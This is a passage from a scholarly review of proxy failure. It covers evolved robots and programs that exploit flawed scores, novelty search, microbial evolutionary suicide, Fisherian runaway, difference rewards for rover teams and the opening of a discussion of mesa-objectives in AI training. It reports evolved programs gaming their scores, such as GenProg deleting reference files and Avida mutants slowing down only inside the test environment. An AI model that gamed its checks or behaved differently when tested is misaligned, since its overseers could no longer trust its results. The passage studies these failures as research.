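The claim therefore holds for a developer who knows nothing about the goal beyond the proxy, but it is too strong for one who can bound the error or sometimes measure the true reward. General-purpose AI systems may well be closer to the first case. Karwowski and colleagues tested their rule only in small worlds, where they could compute the angle directly. They note that estimating occupancy measures in large worlds may take a lot of resources and give noisy results. Their setting is also milder than the worst one Maier and colleagues consider, where the goal has no lower limit and can keep falling, because total discounted reward in a finite world has a lowest possible value.

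The safety margin that Maier and colleagues propose has the same problem. It is a distance from the breaking point, so a developer who has no idea where that point lies can't tell whether a given margin is large enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a proxy carrying only limited information about the goal can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. To rely on this, a developer would still have to find out how limited those capabilities must be, which requires either a bound on the proxy's error or a way to test the results against the goal.

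## What happens when the experimenter's own score is the proxy?

The engineer in the last section trained one forager on a faulty reward. Other experimenters use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and mutates the highest scorers in a population of candidates, such as robot bodies or short pieces of code. The experimenter's aim can influence this search only through the score, which may not match that aim. This mismatch can't arise in worlds like Kanagawa and Doya's, where selection happens only through birth and death and there is no score.

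Evolution copies high-scoring candidates however they earned their scores. Skalse and colleagues' theorems concern whether a faulty reward can be exploited at all, but whether an evolving population finds the exploit depends on how easily mutation can reach it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One story helps explain why exploits are often easy to reach. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each wheel responds to the light sensor on the opposite side and the robot steers smoothly. Many robots instead spun their way to the light. A huge range of connections between sensors and wheels produces spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate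 balance. Spinning did the job well, but a search will also tend to find an exploit first when many more candidates produce it than produce the intended behaviour.

### Bodies that score without walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to evolve ways of travelling over land, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and stiff and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

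Taller bodies score higher by falling. If the program tracks the centre of mass, a thin pole of height h that topples without slipping moves h/2 sideways, which averages h/20 per second over the ten seconds. Doubling its height doubles its score, and evolution can lengthen a body much more easily than it can coordinate several limbs. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began. Falling then added nothing to the score, and his creatures went on to walk, swim and jump.

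Peter Krcah tried a similar repair, but it worked less well. He bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air.

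Errors in simulated physics provide other shortcuts. When Sims evolved swimmers, his simulator used Euler's method, which calculates motion in small time steps and treats speed as constant within each step. The errors grow quickly as movement gets faster. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is now the length of a step and ω is 2π divided by the time one bounce takes. If a bounce takes 600 steps, the weight gains less than 1% in energy over 60 steps. If a bounce takes 60 steps, the energy nearly doubles in the same number of steps. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. After he corrected this and a similar error, later creatures moved in ways that obeyed the laws of physics.

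Nick Cheney and colleagues found that evolution could also make a simulator less accurate. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for soft robots made of fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground during a long step before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells up so strongly that the robots could vibrate their way across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps. Their system also produced more natural movement, including an inchworm-like crawl.

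### Programs that pass the test

The GenProg system evolves repairs for faulty programs, favouring variants that pass more tests. In one trial, it had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

Another experiment scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare, the scoring rule gave every program full marks. This is a case of causal Goodhart, because the program changed the measurement without improving the repair. The researchers responded to such exploits by rewriting the scoring rule or forbidding certain actions,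 and Lehman and colleagues report that this eventually produced working repairs in every GenProg case they describe.

Charles Ofria needed more than one repair to fix a problem in his work with Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves and compete. Programs that perform certain tasks run faster and therefore copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how the programs cope with frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and destroyed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first but later began to rise.

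The test environment always supplied the same inputs. A mutant that stalled on those inputs but copied itself quickly elsewhere could pass the test, and its descendants spread. These programs appeared not to copy themselves at all in the test.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because programs evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The system tested only new mutants, so the unmutated offspring of a mutant that passed inherited its speed without being tested. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This rule acted on the rate he wanted to hold constant, whereas his earlier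 tests had sampled each mutant's behaviour once.

Random inputs solved a similar problem for Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. They evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the program always alternated the two. Networks evolved that ignored what the objects were and ate every second one. Shuffling the order stopped this from working.

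William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' well-tested energy model. The first results put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### A score that is right at the exit and wrong on the way

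In these cases, candidates scored highly without doing what the experimenter wanted. A search can also fail even when the highest score goes to the right candidate. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied this with a simulated robot that has to reach the exit of a maze in a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to walls and four indicate the direction of the exit. A neural network turns the readings into steering and speed.

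The score is a constant minus the robot's distance from the exit when time runs out, so a robot that reaches the exit gets the highest possible score. But some dead ends bring a robot close to the exit, while the correct route first leads further away. A robot that has learned half of that route therefore scores worse than one stuck in a dead end, and selection removes it. Researchers call such a problem deceptive, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the effect as pruning, because the score eliminates the intermediate solutions that the search needs.

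Evolution can take much longer when the intermediate steps are lost. Suppose leaving a dead end takes two mutations, each of which appears in one offspring in 1,000, and the first lowers the score on its own. If selection always discards the first, both have to appear in the same offspring, which happens about once in a million. If the algorithm keeps the first mutant and breeds from it, the two steps take about 2,000 offspring in total.

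Populations sometimes cross such a gap. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function evolves, one that checks whether two numbers are equal. It evolved in about half of their populations. In several, the line of descent included harmful mutations. Two of these halved the program's fitness but made it possible for a later mutation to complete the function.

Selection for immediate success can even stop the search. In another study that Lehman and colleagues describe, digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that mutated less did better in the short run. The mutation rate eventually evolved to zero, and the population could no longer adapt.

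### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, does not reward a robot for getting closer to the exit. It describes each robot's behaviour by the place where it finishes and rewards it for finishing far from where other robots have. The novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusually novel in their time. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores close to zero, however near it is to the exit. Once robots have filled the places that are easy to reach, a newcomer has to steer around corners to get anywhere new. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the exit, so that it knows when to stop.

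To compare the two scores, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks with the same method for both. They also tried giving every robot a random score. The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Distance score | Novelty score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 3 | 39 | 4 |

In the medium maze, the search had to evaluate an average of 56,334 robots with the distance score and 18,274 with the novelty score. In the hard maze, novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations when it succeeded, while the distance score succeeded only three times, no better than chance. (A later passage in the paper says four times.) Counting failed runs, which ended after 250,000 evaluations, novelty search used about 41,500 evaluations per success in the hard maze, and the distance score used more than three million.

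*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested harder mazes, with 100 runs for each method. In the most deceptive maze, the distance score succeeded in no runs, novelty search in 48 and surprise search in 67. Surprise search rewards robots for departing from the behaviour predicted from recent trends.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more broadly that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient will be. The maze results support this as a warning, but the mazes were designed with dead ends, and a difficult task without them could have an informative gradient.

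### When novelty is too easy to find

Novelty is also a proxy. Lehman and Stanley call it a proxy for stepping stones, the intermediate behaviours from which a solution can develop. Novelty worked in the enclosed mazes because a robot could reach new places only by getting better at avoiding walls.

Removing two outer walls from the hard maze let robots drive out into unlimited empty space. A robot could then get a high novelty score by stopping outside at a slightly different place from earlier robots, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 successes with the distance score.

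Describing behaviour in detail didn't cause the same trouble in the enclosed maze, even though it creates many more ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, giving 400 numbers per robot, and performance didn't fall significantly. They suggest that starting with small networks helped, because small networks produce simple, regular behaviour before chaotic behaviour. So the size of the behaviour space matters less than whether a robot can keep finding new behaviour without acquiring useful skills.

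A description of a robot can also leave out too much. When the experimenters divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, novelty search still worked but needed about 117,000 evaluations. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats a robot in a dead end as identical to one equally far from the exit on the correct route, so the robot on the correct route may not count as new.

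The experimenter therefore still has to know something about the task. In a maze, the finishing position is an obvious thing to record because the goal is a position. Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for the objective, so the method is less likely to suit only mazes.

### Keeping the best of each kind

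Later methods combine novelty with a score for quality. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate in each. A candidate competes only with others that behave similarly, so a mediocre one can survive long enough to produce better descendants.

Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They sorted its gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait in each cell. When the real robot was damaged, it could use this collection to find, in under two minutes, a gait that still worked. The researchers had assumed that the cell for walking with no feet on the ground would stay empty, but evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

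This approach helps when a score is misleading on the way to the goal, but it can't correct a score that favours the wrong result. In Sims's original set-up, a tall creature that toppled could still have been the fastest in its cell. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* combines novelty search with a person who selects promising candidates. If that person watches the creatures, they could notice when one is falling instead of walking.

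### How often do scores fail?

We can't answer this question from the stories, because Lehman and colleagues chose them for being surprising. They asked for contributions on research mailing lists and selected a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions.

Published experiments are biased towards success, because researchers usually report the final, working set-up and leave out the scores they had to abandon. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Lehman says these failures also look like the experimenter's own mistakes, so the problem may be more common than the literature suggests. He and his colleagues in the earlier project think a mismatch between score and aim is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, though they base this on experience.

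One proposal is to survey researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey would miss exploits that nobody noticed, and Krcah found his exploit only by watching the creatures. A better measurement would use a fixed set of tasks with the aims written down beforehand. Several researchers would each write a scoring function for every task, and other people would inspect the winning candidates without knowing their scores.

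The stories are better evidence of what is possible. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many of GenProg's original design choices mattered less than its role as an existence proof that a program could automatically generate useful repairs for non-trivial bugs. The empty list and the deleted files are existence proofs too, and neither they nor the successful repairs show how a typical run turns out.

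### When trial and error is too costly

Experimenters made most of the repairs in these stories after the exploit had appeared. In a simulation, a late repair wastes little more than time. Lehman's 2019 paper is mainly about robots and other systems that evolve or operate among people, where a bad first attempt can do damage.

Lehman recommends having people guide evolution by choosing which candidates breed, giving advice or demonstrating acceptable behaviour. People soon tire of judging thousands of candidates, so he suggests training a model to predict their judgements and asking them only about selected cases. This adds another proxy. Lehman points out that a cleaning robot that depends on a person's quick glance at the room might hide the mess under a rug. The human checks would have to be frequent and thorough enough to catch that.

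Lehman also wants different test problems. Evolved robots usually train in bare worlds that contain only walls and whatever the task requires, so they have nothing valuable to break. He proposes adding deep holes or fragile objects to standard mazes, and testing finished robots in environments they did not encounter during evolution. An experimenter could then find out whether a high score came with damage that the score didn't measure.

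Lehman's most distinctive proposal is to use evolution's tendency to find loopholes for testing. The experimenter would take an existing controller, evolve many different situations, and keep those in which the controller fails. Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng had already used novelty search to look for hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and an automatic car-door lock. An unexpected way to score well is less of a problem in this kind of search, because it may reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for. However, the search can find only faults that its simulator can reproduce and its measure of failure can detect. Lehman's paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test his proposals against each other, so it gives no estimate of how many exploits they would catch.

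## What happens when a signal serves each agent and harms the group?

The falling towers in the last section did well because the experimenter's score was wrong. A group can do badly even when no score is wrong, because each agent may follow a signal that correctly tracks its own success and, in doing so, harm the others more than it benefits itself. The group's welfare then declines, and no agent senses that welfare.

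### Payoffs that depend on everyone else

Evolutionary game theory studies replicators, such as genes or strategies, whose frequency depends on how well they spread copies. Its basic tool is the replicator equation:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. The equation does not include mutation, so a strategy that disappears never returns.

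In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose agents meet at random and a share x of them cooperate. A cooperator then earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors always earn 1 + x more, so the share of cooperators shrinks towards zero, and the average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls with it.

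| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Nearly 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the payoffs were constant, the same process would raise the average payoff. Suppose one strategy earned 1.5 and the other earned 3, whatever the rest of the population did. If the two strategies started with equal shares, the average would climb from 2.25 towards 3. With constant payoffs, the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs, which is never negative.

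In the prisoner's dilemma, when the two strategies have equal shares, the replacement of low earners by high earners also adds 0.56 to the average per unit of time. But both strategies earn less as cooperators become rarer, which takes away 1.31, so the average falls.

When half the population cooperates, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1.5 on average. Its partner loses 3.5. The agent's payoff includes the gain but omits the partner's loss, so it tracks the agent's own success exactly but is a poor proxy for the group's. In the "proxy failure" account, a regulator uses a proxy to reward agents. Here, the payoff becomes a proxy without anyone having to set it up.

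### Bacteria that grow themselves to extinction

In the prisoner's dilemma, even a population of defectors earns something. Himeoka and Mitarai (2019), in *Dynamics of bacterial populations under the feast-famine cycles*, simulated a case in which the group can lose everything. Their bacteria share one food supply that arrives at random times. The cells divide while the food lasts and die at a steady rate once it runs out. At each division, the daughter has a one in a thousand chance of growing slightly faster or slower than its parent.

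Fast-growing cells get more of each food delivery but die sooner when they starve. In one version of the simulation, the death rate was 0.001 plus a tenth of the growth rate. The simulation began with 100 cells of the slowest type, and 128 units of food arrived every 1.28 units of time on average.

Himeoka and Mitarai showed that the type with the highest ratio of growth rate to death rate wins the competition. They also derived a formula for how many cells a population of one type can sustain, counted just before food arrives. The table shows the results for four growth rates.

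| Growth rate | Death rate when starving | Growth rate ÷ death rate | Cells sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 5.00 | 54,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 9.09 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 9.90 | 980 |
| 10 | 1.001 | 9.99 | 54 |

Raising the growth rate from 1 to 10 improves the ratio by less than 1% but shrinks the population by about 95%. Selection still favours the faster cells, because the ratio has no maximum. Eventually so few cells remain that one unusually long wait for food kills them all, as happened in the simulation.

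Himeoka and Mitarai then made deliveries larger but rarer, keeping the average supply the same, and populations died out sooner. Doubling the wait between deliveries cut the survival time, averaged over 128 extinctions, to about a quarter when waits were short and to about half when they were long.

Whether this happens depends on the shape of the trade-off. When the death rate rose with the *square* of the growth rate, the ratio peaked at a growth rate of 0.1. Evolution stopped there, and the same formula gives a sustained population of about 50,000 cells. Selection favoured the best competitors in both versions, but in this one they also happened to survive famine well.

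Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that undermines its own survival. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, it occurs in various ecological models but has received little attention from empirical researchers. One laboratory example is the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells gather when starving, and some turn into spores. Cheaters that make few spores on their own make more than their share in mixed groups, and *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that their spread has sometimes caused population crashes and even extinctions.

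### The damage that a head count misses

Harm to a group can also stay hidden until conditions change. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew baker's yeast in sucrose, a sugar that the cells have to break down before they can use it. Cooperators make an enzyme that does this outside the cell membrane. About 99% of the resulting glucose drifts away to other cells, so cheaters that lack the gene can live on it without using resources to make the enzyme.

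Each day, the researchers diluted the cultures 667-fold and let them regrow. Cultures of cooperators alone settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre. Mixed cultures settled at about 57,800, although only 8.6% of their cells were cooperators. The cheaters didn't take over completely because a cooperator keeps about 1% of the glucose it makes, which gives it an advantage when glucose is scarce.

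The mixed population had lost almost nothing in size. But when Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for one day, all six mixed cultures died out, while all six pure ones recovered. That dilution leaves roughly 1.9 cooperators per microlitre in a pure culture but only about 0.16 in a mixed one, too few to supply the other cells with glucose.

A milder change had a similar effect if it came suddenly. When the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed cultures survived. With ten days at 1,333-fold in between, all six survived. The pure cultures survived either way.

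*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves a harsher result for a model of microbes in a vessel with a constant flow of nutrients. In the model, even a tiny number of cheaters eventually drives the whole population extinct, because the ratio of cooperators to cheaters always falls, whereas in the yeast it can rise again. The outcome of cheating therefore varies, and a small private benefit to cooperators can determine whether they coexist with cheaters or the whole population dies out.

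### How restraint can survive

Cooperation can spread in the prisoner's dilemma when agents tend to meet their own kind. Suppose an agent meets a copy of itself with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Cooperators then earn more than defectors whenever 2r exceeds (1 − r)(1 + x), where x is the share of cooperators in the population. If r is above one half, this holds for any x, so cooperation spreads and the average payoff rises with it.

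Living close to relatives can favor restraint, as *Social Bacteriophages* describes in viruses that infect bacteria. In a well-mixed population, highly infectious variants outcompete more restrained ones and may use up their hosts. Where viruses don't travel far, groups with the highly infectious variants grow quickly at first but later lose to groups of restrained ones.

Something similar may have happened in the simulation described in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023). Like Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, it has births and deaths but no score. Thousands of foragers live on a 200 × 400 grid, where food regrows faster next to other food, so little grows back where they have eaten everything. Offspring inherit their parent's neural network with mutations. A run lasts a million steps without a reset.

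In three of five runs, the population collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the explosive growth of both food and foragers, but they didn't isolate the cause. In a surviving run that they studied closely, the foragers nearly exhausted the food. Afterwards, foragers that travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they met coexisted with others that stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread.

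Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved foragers alone, with different amounts of food. Nine took food less readily when it was plentiful. When the researchers let the foragers breed during the test, consumption rose at first, then slowed again. Offspring appear next to their parents, so the food a parent leaves may feed its own young, which Hamon and colleagues propose as a question for later work. Scattering newborns across the grid would test this, because restraint should then become rarer if this explanation is right.

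### Runaway tails

In the early twentieth century, Ronald Fisher described how mate choice can exaggerate a signal until it becomes a burden. Suppose that, at first, peacocks with longer tails are better at finding food. Peahens that prefer long tails then have healthier chicks, and the preference spreads. Their chicks also tend to inherit both the father's gene for a long tail and the mother's gene for preferring one, so the two genes become statistically linked, even if they sit on different chromosomes.

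A simplified calculation shows how the link works. Suppose half of all birds carry a gene for long tails, which shows only in males, and half carry a gene for preferring long tails, which affects only females. At first the two genes are independent. Females with the preference always choose a long-tailed male, and other females mate at random. Each chick gets each gene from either parent with equal probability, and tail length doesn't affect survival.

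After one generation, 55% of the chicks with the tail gene carry the preference, compared with 42% of the others. In the next generation, long-tailed males again father more than their share of chicks, and they now pass on the preference more often than average. The preference rises from 50% to 51.25%, although it does not make the young any healthier. As it spreads, long-tailed males father even more chicks, so the tail gene and the preference can each make the other more common.

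Predators and hunger eventually stop tails from getting longer. If half the females insist on a long tail, a short-tailed male among long-tailed ones can attract only the other half, so he gets half as many mates. Long tails therefore keep their advantage until they halve a male's chance of surviving to breed. A peahen that spends a long time looking for the longest tail also has less time to feed, so selection acts against the preference too.

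Each female's choice of a long-tailed mate can make sense at every stage, because other females will prefer her long-tailed sons. But the males as a group survive less well than short-tailed males would. *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, an online essay, adds that the long-tailed males would do much worse than their plainer ancestors if food became scarcer or predators more common.

One reader of the essay objected that the feedback should be negative. If other females favour a moderately long tail, a female gains nothing by choosing a longer one, and she should prefer a slightly shorter one because long tails reduce survival. This is a good reason to doubt that tails grow without limit. But the argument covers only which choice is best for a female's sons. It leaves out the genetic link between preference and trait, through which the spread of the trait can also spread the preference.

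On a rival view, the tail remains informative. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a signal that burdens its bearer can be honest because of that burden, since a weak male couldn't survive with a huge tail. Another reader of the essay pointed out that daughters benefit by inheriting their father's vigour without his tail. If tails are honest signals, chicks of long-tailed fathers should survive better than other chicks raised under the same conditions. If runaway alone maintains the preference, the sons should be more attractive, but the chicks should survive no better. Both processes could operate in one species, so better survival among the chicks wouldn't rule out runaway.

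Mate choice could in principle drive a population to extinction. Muir and Howard (1999), in *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*, called this the Trojan gene hypothesis. They worked with medaka, a small Japanese fish, and asked what a gene for extra growth would do if it escaped into the wild. According to India Environment Portal's *Trojan fish?*, large unmodified males attracted four times as many mates as small ones. In their computer model, a population of 60,000 died out within 40 generations after 60 modified fish joined it.

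The fourfold advantage alone would let such a gene spread even if its carriers survived at only slightly more than 40% of the normal rate. Half of the carriers are male and leave four times as many young as usual, while the females leave the usual number. Carriers therefore average 2.5 times the usual number, and 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Once every male is large, none gains extra mates from his size, but the poorer survival remains.

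Howard, DeWoody and Muir (2004), in *Transgenic male mating advantage provides opportunity for Trojan gene effect*, later found both parts of the mechanism in real modified medaka, whose males had a large mating advantage but whose offspring survived less well. The extinction is still a prediction, however, and *Full lifecycle assessment of gene flow consistent with fitness differences* notes that the earlier medaka studies had only simulated an invasion. The mechanism also doesn't apply to every fish. In *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations*, paternity tests on 1,138 young carp showed that small males bred successfully alongside large ones, probably because carp spawn in groups.

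### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

An engineer who builds a group of agents can choose what each one is rewarded for. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a theory of how to choose these rewards, and *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, by Agogino and Tumer, applies it to simulated planetary rovers. The engineer wants a high global score, G(z), where z describes the whole system, including what every agent does. Each agent learns from its own private score.

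A good private score should be *aligned* with the global score, so that any action by the agent that raises one also raises the other (Agogino and Tumer call this "factoredness"). It should also be *learnable*, meaning that it depends strongly on the agent's own actions and only weakly on those of others. Giving every agent the global score guarantees alignment, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell whether its own action changed the score.

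The difference evaluation is a compromise:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without agent i).

Agent i can't influence the second term, so any change in its behaviour alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of what the other agents contributed.

Suppose one rover is at site A, which holds 6 units of information, and another has to choose between A and site B, which holds 4. Observing the same site twice adds no information.

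| Second rover's choice | Score as if it were alone | Global score | Difference evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Site B | 4 | 10 | 4 |

A rover scored as if it were alone goes to A and adds nothing to the group's total. The global score and the difference evaluation both favour B. But if the rover tries B in a trial where distant rovers happen to find 7 units less than before, the global score falls by 3, making B look like the worse choice. The difference evaluation still rises from 0 to 4.

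The same method would favor cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A pair of cooperators earns 6 in total, a mixed pair earns 5 and a pair of defectors earns 2. An agent scored by its effect on the pair's total therefore always does better by cooperating.

Agogino and Tumer used evolution to test all three scores. Each rover had its own population of ten small neural networks. In each trial, the rover copied one network, mutated the copy and steered with it for 15 steps. It then added the copy to the population and removed the lowest-scoring network. The value of an observation fell with the square of the rover's distance from the site, and only the closest rover's observation of each site counted.

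In the first test, ten rovers explored sites that stayed in place. Rovers scored as if they were alone learned quickly at first, then stopped improving, and rovers with the global score slowly overtook them. Rovers with the difference evaluation did best by a wide margin. They also did best when sites lost value with each observation, and when 30 rovers faced 30 sites that moved before every trial. In that last test, scoring rovers as if they were alone worked especially badly, probably because it sent several of them to the same valuable sites. Agogino and Tumer report that the difference evaluation improved on the global score by up to 600%.

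Alignment holds only while the other agents' actions stay fixed. If two rovers are both at A, either would gain by moving to B alone, but if both move, the total falls from 6 to 4. A group can also get stuck when a better result requires agents to move together. Suppose two rovers collect 3 units each at separate sites, and a third site yields 10 units only if both work there. Either rover would lower the total by going there alone, so both stay where they are, whether they follow the global score or the difference evaluation.

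The method also needs someone who can write down the global score and estimate what it would be without each agent. That estimate is easy to calculate for the rovers, because a rover affects the global score only at sites where it is the closest observer. If the global score is a faulty proxy for the engineer's aim, every private score will have the same fault.

### A reward for copies of one's genes

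Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents whose learning would serve evolutionary fitness directly. Instead of letting rewards evolve under birth and death, they wrote a reward that counts copies of an agent's genes. At each step, a living agent i receives

rᵢ = the sum of k(i, j) over all living agents j,

where k(i, j) is the share of genes that i and j have in common. An identical copy counts as 1, an agent that shares half its genes counts as ½, and an agent that shares none counts as 0. The sum includes agent i itself. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies that live on after it, with later steps counting for less.

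No animal could sense such a count, but the simulation can calculate it, or estimate the final part from how well the surviving relatives are expected to do. The agent therefore doesn't need to inherit a taste for food or a fear of attackers.

Abrantes and colleagues tested the reward in a 50 × 50 world with five founding families. Agents gather food, eat one unit per step and breed when they have stored enough. They can also attack a neighbour, and if they kill it, they take half its food. In the simpler version, each child is an exact genetic copy of its parent.

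During training, the agents first learned to survive and to attack others. As they got better at finding food, they began to breed, and relatives met and killed one another more often. Then they learned to recognise kin, violence within families fell, and the average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them, and the population grew while the average lifespan fell.

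Blocking attacks within one family at this last stage made that family smaller, so the cannibalism helped the family pass on its genes. Before agents learned to use cannibalism in this way, blocking the attacks made the family larger.

Abrantes and colleagues also compared their learning method with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. Their method produced larger populations with longer lives and more births. When they put the two best families from each method into one world, those trained by CMA-ES consistently died out. This is good evidence for the learning method but weaker evidence for the reward, because CMA-ES scored its candidates by family size, which is nearly the same goal, and was not designed for worlds in which competitors keep changing.

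The reward doesn't protect anyone outside the family. Suppose that killing two unrelated agents frees enough food for one more relative. The killer's reward rises by 1 while the population falls by 1. Twice in one simulation, a family that had fallen behind caught up and disrupted the whole world. The researchers named these episodes the First and Second Family Wars. Even within a family, the reward depends on how many copies are alive at once, so longer lives raise it only by increasing that number.

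To get quicker feedback in some experiments, Abrantes and colleagues replaced the count of relatives with the amount of food those relatives collected. They consider the two rewards almost equivalent in these simple worlds, but the food reward is again a proxy. They didn't use it in the comparison with CMA-ES.

A designer could extend the reward to the whole population by setting k to 1 for every pair of agents, so that each agent receives the total number alive. Agogino and Tumer's rovers had difficulty learning from a similar global score, so the designer would probably want to subtract what the total would have been without the agent. Natural selection would not maintain such a reward by itself in a well-mixed world, because agents that favoured their own families would leave more copies.

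## How far do these results carry over to trained AI systems?

Abrantes and colleagues had to write a reward for copies of genes by hand, because no animal can sense how many copies there are. People like sugar, sex and company, and many use contraception. Some writers on AI risk argue by analogy that selection favoured reproduction but produced a species that pursues other things, so training an AI system on a reward may produce a system that pursues something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of these writers, called this "what happened in the only case we know about". Pope (2022) quotes and disputes the passage in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*.

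Small reinforcement-learning agents provide other cases, and some objections to the analogy with evolution don't apply to them. But they lack abilities that large AI models have, including knowledge of how people train AI.

### Organisms carry out adaptations

The biological part of the argument is older than the AI part. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited trait that past selection favoured, such as a taste for sugar. The organism acts on the taste and never calculates what would leave the most descendants. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

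In their 1990 paper *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides argued that adaptations work today only where conditions resemble past ones in the ways that mattered to the adaptations' design. An evolutionary trap occurs when conditions no longer resemble the past in those ways.

The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects that humans are a success by evolution's measure, since intelligence greatly increased our reproductive success as a species. It adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations. This is a fair reply to the claim that proxies always end in disaster. But the analogy between evolution and AI training needs only the weaker claim that people pursue things other than descendants. Those things can serve reproduction well for a very long time before they stop doing so.

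### The objective of training and the objective of the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes between two objectives. The *base objective* is the standard by which training selects a system, such as its average reward. The *mesa-objective* is a standard that the trained system itself uses to choose what to do.

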